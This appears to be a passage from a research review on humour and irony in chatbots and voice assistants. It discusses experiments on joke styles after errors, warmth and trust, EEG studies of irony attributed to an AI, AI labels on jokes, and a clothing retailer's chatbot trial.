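Jokes might be more useful after a mistake, when they could soften the user's annoyance. *Exploring Humor as a Repair Strategy During Communication Breakdowns with Voice Assistants* (Clausen, Kyhn and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 30 people, most of them Danish computer science students. Each person asked an Amazon smart speaker for songs, a playlist and a podcast, using five versions of the assistant, one for each of the four humour styles and one plain. A researcher secretly controlled the speaker and made each version mishear two of the four requests and ask the person to repeat them. The humorous versions also added a joke.

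People rated each version from 1 to 5.

| Version | Perceived intelligence | Likeability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.07 | 3.89 |
| Affiliative | 3.66 | 4.08 |
| Self-enhancing | 3.53 | 3.89 |
| Aggressive | 2.99 | 2.76 |
| Self-defeating | 2.95 | 3.52 |

The plain version also scored 4.32 for how well it handled the error, against 3.32 for the aggressive version and 2.95 for the self-defeating one. Nineteen of the 30 people thought the aggressive version was the funniest, and one preferred it because "it mocks you". But people evidently did not choose an assistant for how much it made them laugh. When asked which version they would be most likely to use in future, 13 chose the plain one, 11 the affiliative one and only six any of the other three.

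The plain version was the most popular choice, although the affiliative version came close. People did not choose the plain version for seeming human, and some complained that it had little personality. One said it "sounds quite dead", and another said it felt more like talking to a robot.

Clausen and colleagues treated the 150 sets of ratings as if they came from 150 different people, which usually makes real differences harder to detect. The affiliative version scored 0.41 points lower for intelligence than the plain version, a difference that was not statistically significant but could still be real. If it is, even friendly jokes after an error lower a chatbot's rating for intelligence.

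The joking replies were also longer, so part of the preference for the plain version may have been a preference for short answers. Several people complained about the length, and one praised the plain version for its quick responses. Others didn't mind the jokes but wanted them only once in a while.

The self-defeating version did particularly badly here, although self-defeating humour did no measurable harm to the film chatbot. The mistake may explain the difference, because a self-defeating joke is harder to take as modesty when the user has just seen the assistant fail.

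Mishearing a song title is also a trivial error. In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) plan to test whether the seriousness of the error matters. They will ask 160 people to sort boxes online with a simulated warehouse robot that either delivers a box late or fetches the wrong one, then apologises with or without humour. They expect the humorous apology to restore more trust after the small error, but to lose this advantage or even backfire after the larger one. They cite earlier research on service robots suggesting that humour can soften customers' reactions to a failure, but note that it covered single encounters, in which customers do not have to decide whether to rely on the robot again.

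### Jokes in lessons and factual answers

In the experiment by Ceha and colleagues, people spent about 40 minutes teaching a chatbot called Sigma to classify rocks. One version told jokes about rocks, such as that a rock's worst enemy is paper. A second mocked its own learning, for example by saying that it didn't know the feeling of understanding something straight away. The third, serious version made enthusiastic remarks instead, such as that the topic was quite interesting. The comparison was fairly strict, because all three versions were friendly, laughed ("haha") and seemed curious, and each had an 80 per cent chance of adding its own kind of remark after every activity.

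The researchers analysed the results of 53 people in three groups of 17 or 18. Participants rated both joking versions as having more of a sense of humour, but not as funnier, more likeable or more socially able. Those who taught the version with the rock jokes spent longer teaching it, but their scores on a quiz about rocks improved no more than anyone else's. They also reported being more motivated by external reasons, such as payment, which one would not expect if the jokes had made the lesson more absorbing. Some of the differences between the groups are probably due to chance, because the researchers compared dozens of measures among so few people.

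People were less likely to enjoy teaching the self-defeating version of Sigma, though they more often explained things to it in their own words. Several took its jokes as a judgment of their teaching, and one said the self-deprecation made them feel they weren't doing a good job. Another thought the same jokes made Sigma feel like a relative or a peer "rather than a robot". A chatbot pupil that seems more human may also be more discouraging to teach.

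Six people in the group that got the rock jokes wanted fewer of them. The chatbot had an 80 per cent chance of making a pun after every activity. At that rate a pun soon becomes routine, so the experiment is better evidence about constant joking than about occasional jokes.

Humour could do more damage when people rely on an agent for facts. Jonas and Taddicken, in *Empathic, humorous, and…trustworthy?*, tested this in Germany with a nearly ten-minute video of a human-machine conversation about nutritional supplements. The machine mostly gave factual answers, with a few jokes and expressions of empathy. Viewers moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how trustworthy the machine seemed at each moment.

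In a laboratory, 36 people gave an average rating of 66 over the whole video. The average fell to between 33 and 39 after every joke, then quickly recovered. Ratings were highest when the machine cited sources, explained risks or drew distinctions. Most expressions of empathy made little difference, perhaps because people hear phrases such as "I can understand that" as routine politeness.

The researchers then showed the video online to 503 people selected to match the German population in age, gender and education. They sorted them into four groups by how their ratings changed.

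| Group | Share | Response to the jokes |
|---|---|---|
| Distrusted the machine throughout | 7% | Little change from a very low level |
| Moderate trust, more sceptical of AI | 30% | Trust fell after every joke |
| Moderate trust, saw the machine as quite human | 44% | Trust fell after some jokes |
| High trust, saw the machine as most human | 19% | No notable fall |

People who saw the chatbot as more human tended to trust it more, but the largest group thought it quite human and still marked it down for joking. In interviews, people described the jokes as unprofessional and put on. One said the humour was meant to increase trust but "actually makes me trust it less".

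The falls may overstate how much belief people lost. One interviewee moved the slider down because the jokes didn't fit, even though the information still seemed trustworthy. With only one slider, people could not show they disliked a remark without also lowering their trust rating. The researchers also had no version of the video without jokes, so nobody knows whether viewers would have trusted the machine more at the end if it had been serious throughout. The quick recoveries suggest any lasting difference would have been much smaller than the momentary falls.

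Few studies have tested whether jokes lead people to reveal more about themselves. *Humanizing Chatbots* (Afrouzi and Farivar, 2025) proposes an experiment on whether a chatbot's humour increases social presence and trust, and so makes customers disclose more. The closest evidence so far comes from the gift shop experiment, where a funny greeting made people say they were more willing to leave an email address.

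### Is it the humour or the warmth?

An agent that tells a friendly joke may seem more human just because it is warm, rather than because it is funny. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of warmth without adding humour. In the study, 115 people talked to chatbots running on Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. For about half of them, the researchers changed the chatbot's instructions to give it low, medium or high warmth and, separately, low, medium or high competence. Each person in this group tried all nine combinations and rated them on seven-point scales.

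| Change in the chatbot | Effect on perceived humanlikeness | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Low to medium warmth | +1.02 | +0.54 |
| Low to high warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Low to high competence | No significant effect | +2.31 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, while competence made people trust it. If friendly jokes work mainly by conveying warmth, they should likewise make a chatbot seem more human but increase trust only a little. If a joke makes the chatbot look incompetent, as a self-defeating joke after an error might, the loss of trust could easily outweigh the gain.

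Raising warmth from low to medium produced most of the benefit. Raising it from medium to high made no significant difference to humanlikeness or trust. This may help explain why the affiliative film chatbot did no better than the control. GPT-4o is polite and encouraging without special instructions, so friendly jokes may only have moved it from medium to high warmth. The same jokes might add much more to a curt booking system.

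Kadambi and colleagues also write that high friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human. This is only a possibility, because their test for a combined effect of friendliness and competence was not significant. The subject of the conversation had a clearer effect. People who discussed relationships or lifestyle rated the chatbot at 4.09 for humanlikeness, against 3.32 for those who discussed history or biology. A joke about dating might therefore seem more human than one about cell division, partly because of its subject.

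Larger experiments suggest that a chatbot's conversational style matters about as much as its other humanlike features, but that neither has a large effect. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment with about 2,400 people in several countries. A more sociable style raised ratings of humanlikeness by 0.18 points, other humanlike design features raised them by 0.20, and both together raised them by 0.39, roughly the sum of the separate effects. Participants rated the most humanlike version no more intelligent, competent or conscious than the least humanlike one.

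*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reports an experiment with eight versions of a chatbot, which varied in whether the name, picture and writing style were human or machine-like. Writing style made the most difference, but the version people saw explained only 1.6 per cent of the variation in how human they thought the chatbot was. The rest came from sources such as differences between the people and noise in the ratings. A joke is only one part of a writing style, so adding one to an already friendly chatbot would probably have a small effect that takes a large experiment to detect.

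A chatbot can also be too warm. *CompanionSim* (2026) describes experiments in which chatbots that claimed to have a relationship with the user seemed less likeable, less human and less trustworthy. Some affiliative jokes come close to claiming such a relationship. A stranger who says "you and I are hopeless at this" assumes a familiarity that the listener may not feel. If a chatbot says it, the user may start to think about what the chatbot is.

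Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Vibe Check*, found a similar limit for personality in general. They asked 150 people to plan a trip with a chatbot whose personality was reserved, moderate or highly expressive. The moderate version scored better than the reserved one on all six measures, including humanlikeness and trust. People also found it more intelligent and likeable than the highly expressive version, but not significantly more humanlike. The study did not vary humour, but a chatbot that jokes in every reply probably resembles the highly expressive version.

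### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they compared humour with different things.

| Experiment | Who wrote the jokes | What the joking agent was up against | Result for friendly humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lekaviciute and colleagues | The researchers | A neutral greeting of similar length | More engagement |
| Ceha and colleagues | Paid writers | Enthusiastic remarks, equally frequent | More time spent, no more learning |
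| Clausen and colleagues | The researchers | Shorter, plain replies | No clear advantage |
| Dregger and colleagues | GPT-4o, during the chat | Ordinary GPT-4o | No clear advantage |

A chatbot that jokes can outperform a cold one more easily than a fluent, friendly one, and the chatbots used for comparison have improved a great deal. When Shin and colleagues did their experiments, many people knew chatbots as stiff menus of stock replies, so a joke was a large step towards human conversation. The control chatbot in the film experiment could already discuss anyone's taste in cinema. A company that wants to know whether humour would improve its current chatbot should therefore compare that chatbot with a version that jokes, as Dregger and colleagues did, rather than use a deliberately dull chatbot as the control.

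The task matters too. A user choosing a film or a present is looking for amusement. Somebody asking about the risks of supplements wants facts, and somebody repeating a command to a speaker wants it to work. Dybala and colleagues argued that humour is more important for agents meant for entertainment or company. Their pun-making chatbot, which did well, was one of these. But the task can't fully explain the results, because friendly jokes did not measurably improve the film chatbot either.

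When researchers write jokes in advance instead of letting a model make them up, they can discard the weak ones and know that everybody in the group will see the same joke. But scripted jokes lack the main attraction of a witty remark, which is that it responds to what the other person has just said. A live model can respond in this way, but it can also joke at the wrong moment or repeat itself. Since the film chatbot differed from the scripted agents in its jokes, its task and its control, the results don't show which of these mattered most. Researchers could isolate the effect of the jokes by giving one group the model's live jokes and another group jokes that a comedian had picked from the model's earlier conversations, with the same task and control for both.

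The experiments also differed in length of use, though none of them tested this properly. People in the gift shop saw a single greeting, which was too brief to tire of. The rock lesson had puns for 40 minutes, and some of the teachers plainly tired of them.

### Irony is almost untested

Hardly any of this research shows what irony does by itself. Clausen and colleagues and Dregger and colleagues both count sarcasm as aggressive humour, along with teasing and ridicule. So when satisfaction fell with the aggressive versions, the cause could have been the irony, the insult or both. The affiliative versions don't show which, since the rock jokes, for example, were puns and riddles.

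Irony doesn't have to target anyone, and a remark like Anna's "Lovely weather" may even bring two walkers closer. Users may well enjoy this kind of irony from a chatbot but dislike sarcasm about themselves. The aggressive speaker's popularity as the funniest of the five suggests that a sharper tone has some appeal. An ironic remark about the situation might keep that appeal without the insult.

A direct test could use a chatbot that has to tell passengers about a flight delayed by a storm. All of them would get the same facts, followed by one of four remarks of about the same length:

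- A literal one: "The weather is terrible today."
- A pun: "Your plans are up in the air, unlike your plane."
- Irony about the situation: "Lovely weather for flying."
- Sarcasm about the passenger: "Great day you picked to fly."

If the argument from the intentional stance is right, the ironic remark should make the chatbot seem more human than the pun. If only friendliness matters, the pun should make it seem just as human. Comparing the last two remarks would show how much of the harm comes from targeting the user.

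The researchers would also have to ask passengers what they thought the chatbot meant. Someone who takes "Lovely weather for flying" literally may doubt what the chatbot says about the delay. The main comparison should include these passengers as well as those who got the joke, because a company that gives its chatbot a sense of irony can't limit it to passengers who will understand it.

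## Experiments that change only who is said to be speaking

In most of those experiments, the joking chatbot differed from the plain one in more than humour, and its replies were often longer or warmer. Some researchers avoid this problem by keeping the words identical and changing only who people believe wrote them. For example, one group reads a remark believing that a person wrote it, and another group reads the same remark believing that an AI did. If the researchers assign people at random and the groups are large enough, any difference in the responses must come from what people believe about the two kinds of speaker.

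In the 1990s, Morkes, Kernal and Nass delivered the same jokes through a supposed person and a computer. This design is a poor test of how funny or ironic an AI is, since a person may have written every word. The label can also change several beliefs at once. Someone who sees "AI" may think that the speaker has no feelings, often gets things wrong, or copied the joke from a website.

### What brain potentials can show

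Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, combined this design with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures small voltages through electrodes on the scalp. The response to a single word is tiny and mixed with other brain activity. Researchers therefore present many sentences, line up the recordings at the moment a key word appears, and average them, which mostly cancels out unrelated activity. They label each remaining peak by its direction (P for positive, N for negative) and its approximate timing in milliseconds.

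| Brain potential | Time after the key word | What researchers usually link it to |
|---|---|---|
| P200 | About 0.2 seconds | Early attention and the first sign that a word doesn't fit |
| N400 | About 0.4 seconds | Retrieving a word's meaning and fitting it to the context |
| P600 | From about 0.5 seconds | Reinterpreting a sentence that fails on first reading |
| Late positive potential | Often a second or more | Emotional response and evaluation |

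"He spread the warm bread with socks" produces a large N400. But context matters more than general knowledge. Spotorno and colleagues describe an experiment with a story about a peanut that behaves like a person. After that story, "The peanut was salted" produced a larger N400 than "The peanut was in love".

Spotorno and colleagues also recorded the brain activity of 20 students in Lyon as they read stories in which, for instance, one opera singer tells another, "Tonight we gave a superb performance." The last word produced a larger P600 when the pair had sung off key than when they had sung beautifully. Most earlier studies of irony had also found a larger P600 for ironic remarks.

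Reasoning backwards from a P600 to a particular thought is much harder. Researchers first linked the P600 to grammatical errors, but metaphors and indirect requests can also increase it. According to *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), a grammatical sentence with an odd meaning can too. The effect is also unreliable. Delogu (2025) cites a review of experiments on words that didn't fit their sentence, and only about a third of those experiments found a P600 effect along with the N400 effect. A bigger P600 doesn't mean better understanding, either. A reader might show a small one because she understood the irony easily, or because she never looked for any.

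### Fried chicken and a compliment

Rao and colleagues tested 59 native Mandarin speakers, with an average age of 23. They read short dialogues in which one speaker made a statement and another replied. In one ironic dialogue, the first speaker says, "I ate fried chicken all day today," and the reply is, "You ate so healthily!" In the literal version, the first speaker ate salad. Each participant read 40 ironic dialogues, 40 literal ones and 80 neutral ones that helped disguise the study's purpose.

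The researchers had scripted everything, but they told 30 people that both speakers were human and 29 that the replies came from an AI companion. They described the AI as a system developed in their laboratory, so that people would not bring in their opinions of a particular product. The irony was obvious, as twenty other people had rated the ironic replies at 6.59 out of 7 for irony and the literal ones at 1.59.

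After the recording, participants judged whether each reply fitted the statement literally. If it didn't, they classified it as irony, a misunderstanding, politeness or something else. The table gives the two main categories and the brain responses. Each brain effect is the average voltage after ironic replies minus the average after literal ones, in microvolts (millionths of a volt).

| | Replies attributed to an AI | Replies attributed to a human |
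|---|---|---|
| Classed as irony | 634 | 842 |
| Classed as misunderstanding | 455 | 177 |
| P200 effect | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| P600 effect | 0.35 | 0.62 |

People took 58 per cent of the replies in these two categories as irony when they came from the AI, and 83 per cent when they came from a human.

Rao and colleagues had described three possible outcomes in advance. If people took the full intentional stance towards the AI, attributing beliefs and aims to it as they would to a person, the two groups should respond alike. If they did not take it at all, they should mostly see mistakes. The results fell in between, which the researchers call a *partial* intentional stance. People accepted that an AI could mean something other than what it wrote, but they were less ready to assume this of an AI than of a person.

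Once people had classed a reply as ironic, however, the source label made little difference to whether they saw it as friendly humour or as sarcasm. This suggests that the difficulty for an ironic AI is getting people to notice the irony.

### Missing intentions or expected mistakes?

The results have a simpler explanation, which is that people expect AI to make mistakes. A reader who sees praise for a day of fried chicken has to weigh two possibilities:

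odds of irony = P(speaker says it ironically) / P(speaker says it by mistake).

The odds that people took a remark as irony rather than a misunderstanding were 842 to 177, or about 4.8, when the speaker was labelled human and 634 to 455, or about 1.4, when it was labelled an AI. The AI label therefore cut the odds by a factor of 3.4. People may have thought the AI was as likely as a human to be ironic but 3.4 times as likely to misunderstand, or that it understood as well as a human but was 3.4 times less likely to be ironic. The counts fit both explanations and any mixture of the two.

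Neither requires people to doubt that the AI has intentions. They may think the same of a solemn colleague, or one who is hard of hearing. People do treat human speakers this way. *Impact of social knowledge about the speaker on irony understanding* reports that brain activity during irony differed within a quarter of a second depending on whether the speaker had a stereotypically sarcastic occupation. The speakers were all human, so doubts about whether they had minds can't explain the difference.

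Counting "misunderstanding" as evidence against the intentional stance is also odd. Someone who thinks the AI mistook fried chicken for health food has credited it with a false belief, which on Dennett's account is still taking the stance. Rao and colleagues treat these answers as closer to a mechanical explanation, and some participants may have meant that the program had malfunctioned, but the answer "misunderstanding" doesn't distinguish a malfunction from a false belief.

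The brain data may not add much to the classifications. Suppose that only replies people took as irony produced the extra P600. The AI group took fewer of them that way, so its average effect should have been smaller for that reason alone:

0.62 × (58 / 83) ≈ 0.43 microvolts.

The measured effect was 0.35, with a margin of error from 0.21 to 0.49, which is consistent with the simple explanation. The assumption is crude, because apparent mistakes can also produce a P600. But comparing only the replies that each person later called ironic would be more informative than comparing the overall averages.

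The statistics also make the difference look more certain than it is. The analysis used more than 260,000 readings because it counted each electrode separately for each dialogue. It allowed for some people having higher voltages overall than others, but for the P600 it did not allow for some people responding more strongly to irony than others. With only about 30 people in each group, a few strong responders could affect the result a good deal. Rao and colleagues also report that the P300, a potential they associate with surprise, was comparable in the two groups. But the margin of error on that difference was about one microvolt either way, which is wider than any of the effects in the table, so the groups could have differed considerably.

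Participants' opinions of AI give a further reason for caution. Those who rated AI as more sincere showed smaller P200 and P600 effects for its irony. Rao and colleagues conclude that irony takes less effort to understand from a speaker who seems sincere. Yet in the main comparison they interpret a smaller P600 as a sign that people made less effort to find an intention. Both could be true, but then the size of the P600 alone can't show which is happening. In an earlier draft, Rao and colleagues described almost the same coefficients as larger effects and concluded that these participants process AI more as they would a human.

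Expectations about mistakes seem to explain some of the team's other results. In an earlier experiment that Rao and colleagues summarise, odd meanings produced a smaller N400 and grammatical errors a larger P600 when people thought a language model had written the text. The researchers suggested that people expect language models to get facts wrong but to write grammatically. If so, people may have reacted less to the fried-chicken remark because it looked like the kind of mistake they expect from a language model.

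On the evidence of Filimonova, Cowan and colleagues (2026), in *Does the brain similarly process information from an AI vs. a human*, this can't be a general habit of discounting whatever an AI says. They showed 29 people true, false and obscure statements in Spanish, such as one that a dog's tongue is black, each with an icon for a human or an AI source. False statements produced a larger N400 than true ones whichever icon appeared, and the label didn't change how true people thought the statements were. The label did affect some responses at the start of the sentence. These are preliminary results from a small group, and the study could have missed a modest effect of the label.

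Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how familiar participants were with AI or how clever they thought it was. They also suggest that some participants may have found the scripted dialogues unnatural but been reluctant to accuse a person of misunderstanding. Calling the AI a laboratory system may have widened the difference between the groups, since people might expect a prototype to be less reliable than a famous product. To help separate these explanations, the researchers could tell a third group that the replies came from a person who was distracted or still learning Mandarin. If that person's irony failed as often as the AI's, there would be little need to suppose that people are less willing to attribute intentions to machines.

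### The same puns from a person and an AI

The same team ran a related experiment on puns with 57 people. Participants read the set-up of a joke, tried to guess the punch line, and then saw the answer from a partner they believed was either a person or an AI. Some of the answers were puns and others were unfunny controls.

The label made no significant difference to how funny or understandable people found the puns. On average, puns scored 1.94 points above the controls when attributed to the AI and 1.63 points above them when attributed to a human.

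The brain responses differed much more. The N400 effect (the response to puns minus the response to controls) was −0.26 microvolts for the AI and −1.31 for the human. The late positive potential was larger for the AI, at 2.68 microvolts compared with 0.27 for the human. The researchers suggest that people expected little from an AI's jokes, so they put less effort into processing the clash of meanings at first and then had more to revise when the AI showed that it knew idioms and internet slang.

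Surprise at the speaker is at least as likely as secret enjoyment to explain why the late positive potential was about ten times as large for the AI's puns. The potential was larger for answers people found funnier, but their ratings showed nothing close to a tenfold difference in amusement. The guessing task also makes the result harder to interpret, because people learned whether their own guess was right when the punch line appeared, and they may have cared less about being outwitted by a program.

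During the session, the N400 effect grew in both groups, but more slowly with the AI. The late positive potential grew with the AI and stayed roughly level with the human. The researchers propose that people revised their low opinion of the AI further with each successful pun. If the puns were surprising because people expected bad ones, one might have predicted that the surprise would fade as good puns accumulated. The researchers describe these analyses as exploratory, and an early draft had reported that the AI's N400 effect was shrinking, so the trend needs a new experiment before anyone relies on it.

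### Does an AI label spoil a joke?

Results from larger sets of jokes are mixed. *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression* (Bower and Steyvers, 2021) used 60 jokes by people on Reddit and 20 by GPT-2, an early language model. In the first experiment, 43 people rated each joke from 0 to 5 and guessed whether a human or an AI had written it. Jokes by people averaged 3.16 when raters were sure that a human had written them, and 1.28 when raters were sure that an AI had.

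This result may not show prejudice against AI, because people may have guessed each joke's author from its quality, which would have been sensible given that GPT-2's jokes were much worse. In the second experiment, Bower and Steyvers removed the guessing by giving each human joke a human label for some of 83 new participants and an AI label for the others. The jokes averaged 2.83 with the human label and 2.77 with the AI label, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference over a difference by about seven to one. The AI label didn't lower the ratings even though participants also saw GPT-2's own jokes, which carried the same label and averaged only 1.42.

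*Evaluating Human Perception and Bias in AI-Generated Humor* (Joshi, 2025) found a clearer penalty. The study analysed how 174 people in six groups rated jokes by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by people. The AI's jokes averaged 3.34 out of 5 in a group that didn't know their source and 2.93 in a group that knew an AI had written them.

Joshi attributes the gap to preconceptions about AI, but such preconceptions should have produced a gap from the start, and there was hardly any.

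| Average rating of AI jokes | First seven jokes | Last seven jokes |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 2.99 | 3.48 |
| Source stated | 2.91 | 2.97 |

The groups began 0.08 points apart and finished 0.51 apart. Knowing the source may have stopped people from coming to like the jokes, or the first group may have contained a few people who became more generous, which could easily happen with only about 30 people in each group. The figures also weaken Joshi's conclusion that people come to appreciate AI humour with exposure, because people who knew throughout that the jokes were an AI's barely changed their ratings.

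Joshi also reports that people could not tell AI jokes from human ones, since only 43 per cent of their guesses were correct. But these participants saw only AI jokes, so the figure reflects how often they answered "AI", and anyone who always gave that answer would have scored 100 per cent. The result does suggest that the jokes often passed for human work.

Bower and Steyvers tested the label more strongly because each person rated jokes under both labels, so a generous rater raised both averages. Their jokes were identical under the two labels, as were Joshi's and the puns in the EEG experiment. One of the three comparisons found no difference, another found that the AI label lowered ratings by about 0.4 points, and the third found a slight advantage for the AI label that could be chance. Any general penalty for labelling a joke as AI is probably small. That is good news for companies that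 have to tell users they are talking to software, although attitudes to AI may have changed since 2021.

### Why irony depends more on the speaker

A reader can enjoy a pun such as "a jab well done" even if she thinks the program produced it by accident, because the wording contains most of what she needs. Nothing in the wording of "You ate so healthily!" is odd, so she can recognise the irony only by deciding that the speaker knows the meal was unhealthy. That is hard to do if she doubts that an AI has understood the conversation.

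*Is there a “mind” behind the music?* (Wu and Holmes, 2026) reports that people can be less inclined to imagine a story while listening to music when they think an AI composed it. Imagining a story seems to depend partly on a sense of common ground with the composer. This may be similar to irony, which depends on common ground with the speaker.

The results of the pun and irony experiments are hard to compare directly. Participants in the pun experiment rated how funny the puns were, while those in the irony experiment said what they thought the speaker was doing. The people who read puns also knew to expect jokes. If a chatbot slipped "a jab well done" into an ordinary message about vaccines, some users would take it for a typing error. Irony might also do better if people knew to expect it. A fairer test would put both into the same conversation without warning, and readers of each would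 be asked whether it was funny and whether the speaker meant it.

Failed irony also does more harm than a failed pun, which is just a weak joke. If a diet assistant praises a day of fried chicken and the user takes it literally, the assistant appears not to know what a healthy diet is, and the user has a reason to distrust its next piece of advice. In the experiment, 42 per cent of the AI's remarks in the two main categories were taken literally, although they were about as obvious as irony gets. Subtler remarks would probably fail more often.

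Irony may make an agent seem more human than puns do, as the intentional stance suggests, but perhaps only to users who recognise the irony. Users who mistake it for an error may find the agent more machine-like than before, so an average over both groups could show no effect.

An agent might reduce the risk of seeming to have misread the message by first showing that it understood, as in "Fried chicken for breakfast, lunch and dinner. You ate so healthily!" The extra words might also make the remark less funny, since part of the pleasure of irony is working it out. Rao and colleagues' method could measure both effects, by adding the same sentence to the replies attributed to the human and to the AI and checking whether the gap in the classifications closes.

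## What field trials and released products show

Unlike most laboratory volunteers, customers need something from the chatbot they are using, and a joke may get in their way. In the best field trial to include humour, humanlike features helped a shop's chatbot complete more transactions. The joke appeared to matter most, but the trial was too small to confirm this. Released products show more clearly how humour can go wrong. For example, Google's search engine presented satire as advice, and OpenAI's training for a playful personality led its models to mention goblins in unrelated answers.

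### Selling clothes to a chatbot

For *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2020) worked with an American retailer that buys used clothes from the public. Customers described their clothes to a chatbot in Facebook Messenger, and the chatbot offered them a price. The researchers counted a sale as complete once the customer had accepted the offer, given their contact details and received a shipping label.

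The experiment covered 323 customers in November and December 2018. For each one, the software decided at random whether to add each of three features:

- **Social presence:** a human first name, casual wording, read receipts and a sign that the chatbot was typing. One version began "Hi I'm Teddy", while the plain version called itself an automated service bot.
- **Delay:** a pause before each message, as if somebody were typing it at 70 words a minute.
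- **Humour:** one of four inoffensive stock jokes, just before the price.

Schanke and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the number of humanlike cues mattered. They reasoned that one joke would not make a chatbot seem human, but several cues together might.

| Humanlike features | Estimated share of customers who completed a sale |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| One | 9.3% |
| Two | 7.6% |
| All three | 13.4% |

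Only the version with all three features differed from the plain version by a statistically significant amount. That difference depends on few people, since only 27 of the 323 customers completed a sale. Random assignment would put about 40 customers in each of these two groups, so the widest gap in the table is roughly one sale against five.

A second trial, in the summer of 2019, gives firmer support. It compared the plain chatbot with one that had only the social presence features, and neither version told jokes. Among 546 customers, those features raised completed sales by about 5 percentage points (p = 0.046).

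The humanlike features also made customers more sensitive to the price. The retailer normally offered $3.50 per item, and the researchers varied this at random. If *x* is the number of dollars per item above or below the usual offer, their estimates for the percentage of customers completing a sale are

plain chatbot: 1.7 − 5.8*x*

all three features: 12.6 + 15.3*x*.

At the usual price, the humanlike chatbot does far better than the plain one. At 50 cents less, the formulas give 4.6 and 5.0 per cent, so its advantage almost disappears. At 50 cents more, the humanlike chatbot reaches 20 per cent, while the formula for the plain one gives a negative number, which is impossible and shows how little data there was on the plain chatbot.

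Schanke and colleagues suggest that a humanlike chatbot makes people think about fairness or start to negotiate. They cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. In some, people refused low offers more often when the offers came from a person than from a computer. Another experiment found the reverse, so their explanation is only a possibility.

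The features seem to have mattered most when the chatbot asked for personal details. An estimated 9 per cent of customers with the plain version gave the size of their box, but only 2 per cent also gave their legal name. With all three features, about 16 per cent gave the box size, and nearly all of them also gave their name and phone number. The numbers of people are again small, but these customers actually gave their details, whereas people in the gift shop experiment only said that they would.

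Customers probably did not mistake the chatbot for an employee. In a separate test, 54 people recruited online dealt with either the fully humanlike chatbot or a human agent. They rated the chatbot's humanlikeness at 2.97 out of 6 and the human agent's at 3.93. Another 52 people tended to like the chatbot more when it was called "Customer Service Chatbot" than when it had a human name. Schanke and colleagues conclude that the extra sales did not depend on hiding that the agent was software. That seems likely, but the naming test measured how much people liked the chatbot, not whether they would sell their clothes through it.

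### Was it the joke?

Schanke and colleagues had too few customers to compare every combination of features, so they ran a simpler analysis, which assumes that each feature has the same effect whether or not the others are present. The ranges below are 95 per cent margins of error calculated from their figures.

| Feature | Change in completed sales (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Humour | +6.7 | 0.4 to 13.0 |
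| Social presence | +1.8 | −4.3 to 7.9 |
| Delay | −1.2 | −7.1 to 4.7 |

Only the range for humour excludes zero, which is not enough to conclude that the joke worked and the other features did not. The gap between humour and social presence here could easily be due to chance, and the second trial found an effect of social presence that this analysis had missed. Schanke and colleagues call these results "far from conclusive".

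Another problem with the comparison is that customers who did not get a joke were asked to wait while the chatbot calculated the estimate, and then sat through a five-second pause. The joke may have helped by filling the wait, in which case a fact about recycling clothes might have done just as well.

The delay affected price sensitivity, but humour had no measurable effect. Perhaps customers take a slow reply, but not a stock joke, as a sign that a person has considered the offer. If so, a shop could use jokes without making customers more sensitive to price, but this too needs a larger trial.

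The researchers also recruited 426 people online to try the chatbot with one feature or none. Participants liked the joking version more than the plain one, and the slow version less. Real customers might mind the delay less than these participants, who earned a fixed payment and so made less per hour when the chatbot was slow.

The trial is also old, and a scripted chatbot of 2018 left more room for improvement than a modern language model does. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) reports a more recent field experiment with 282 users of an American travel-planning service built on OpenAI's models. One version of the service was instructed to be enthusiastic, with emojis where appropriate, another was instructed to be neutral, and a third had no instructions about tone. Users wrote longer messages to the enthusiastic version than to either of the others, which suggests that tone can still matter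 when the alternative is an ordinary language model. But the experiment tested enthusiasm rather than humour, and longer messages could mean either that users were enjoying themselves or that they had more to explain.

A trial would have to be far larger to detect a realistic effect of humour. Suppose a joke raises the share of customers who complete a sale from 8 to 9 per cent, a gain many retailers would welcome. A retailer would need about 12,000 customers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Large retailers could run such a trial. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025) reports large field experiments at an online retailer, which tested the effect of adding generative AI but not of having it joke. Four uses of the technology raised sales, by an estimated $5 per consumer a year in total, without increasing returns or lowering ratings.

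Such a trial should also record customers' moods. *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2021) found that humanlike chatbots can make angry customers less satisfied and less inclined to buy again, because they raise unrealistic expectations. People selling old clothes are rarely angry. A joke that helps with them may do harm with people making complaints, and an average over both groups would hide the difference.

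### What people ask Alexa for fun

In all of these trials, the chatbot started the joking. Users also start it, and they did so long before assistants could handle it well. In *Alexa, What Do You Do for Fun?*, Shani, Libov and colleagues (2021) studied playful requests to Amazon's voice assistant. They used 400 shopping requests that professional annotators had marked as "user is playing around". They also wrote more than 1,400 patterns that playful requests might follow and searched for them in a sample of one week's traffic.

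They sorted the requests using the three classic theories of humour.

| Theory | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relief | Breaks a taboo | "What does a fart sound like?" |
| Incongruity | Asks for something impossible | "Turn off the moon" |
| Incongruity | Asks for an absurd quantity | "Order 80 feet tall ketchup bottle" |
| Incongruity and superiority | Treats the assistant as a person or a robot with a private life | "Will you go on a date with me?" |
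| Superiority | Makes a cultural reference that the assistant may miss | "Who let the dogs out?" |

The most common kind of play that Shani and colleagues observed was personification, their term for treating Alexa as a person or a robot with a private life. It was still a negligible share of all requests. For privacy reasons, the researchers saw totals rather than individual requests, so they could find only the kinds of joke they had thought to search for. Some of their guesses were wrong, such as that people would try to order countries.

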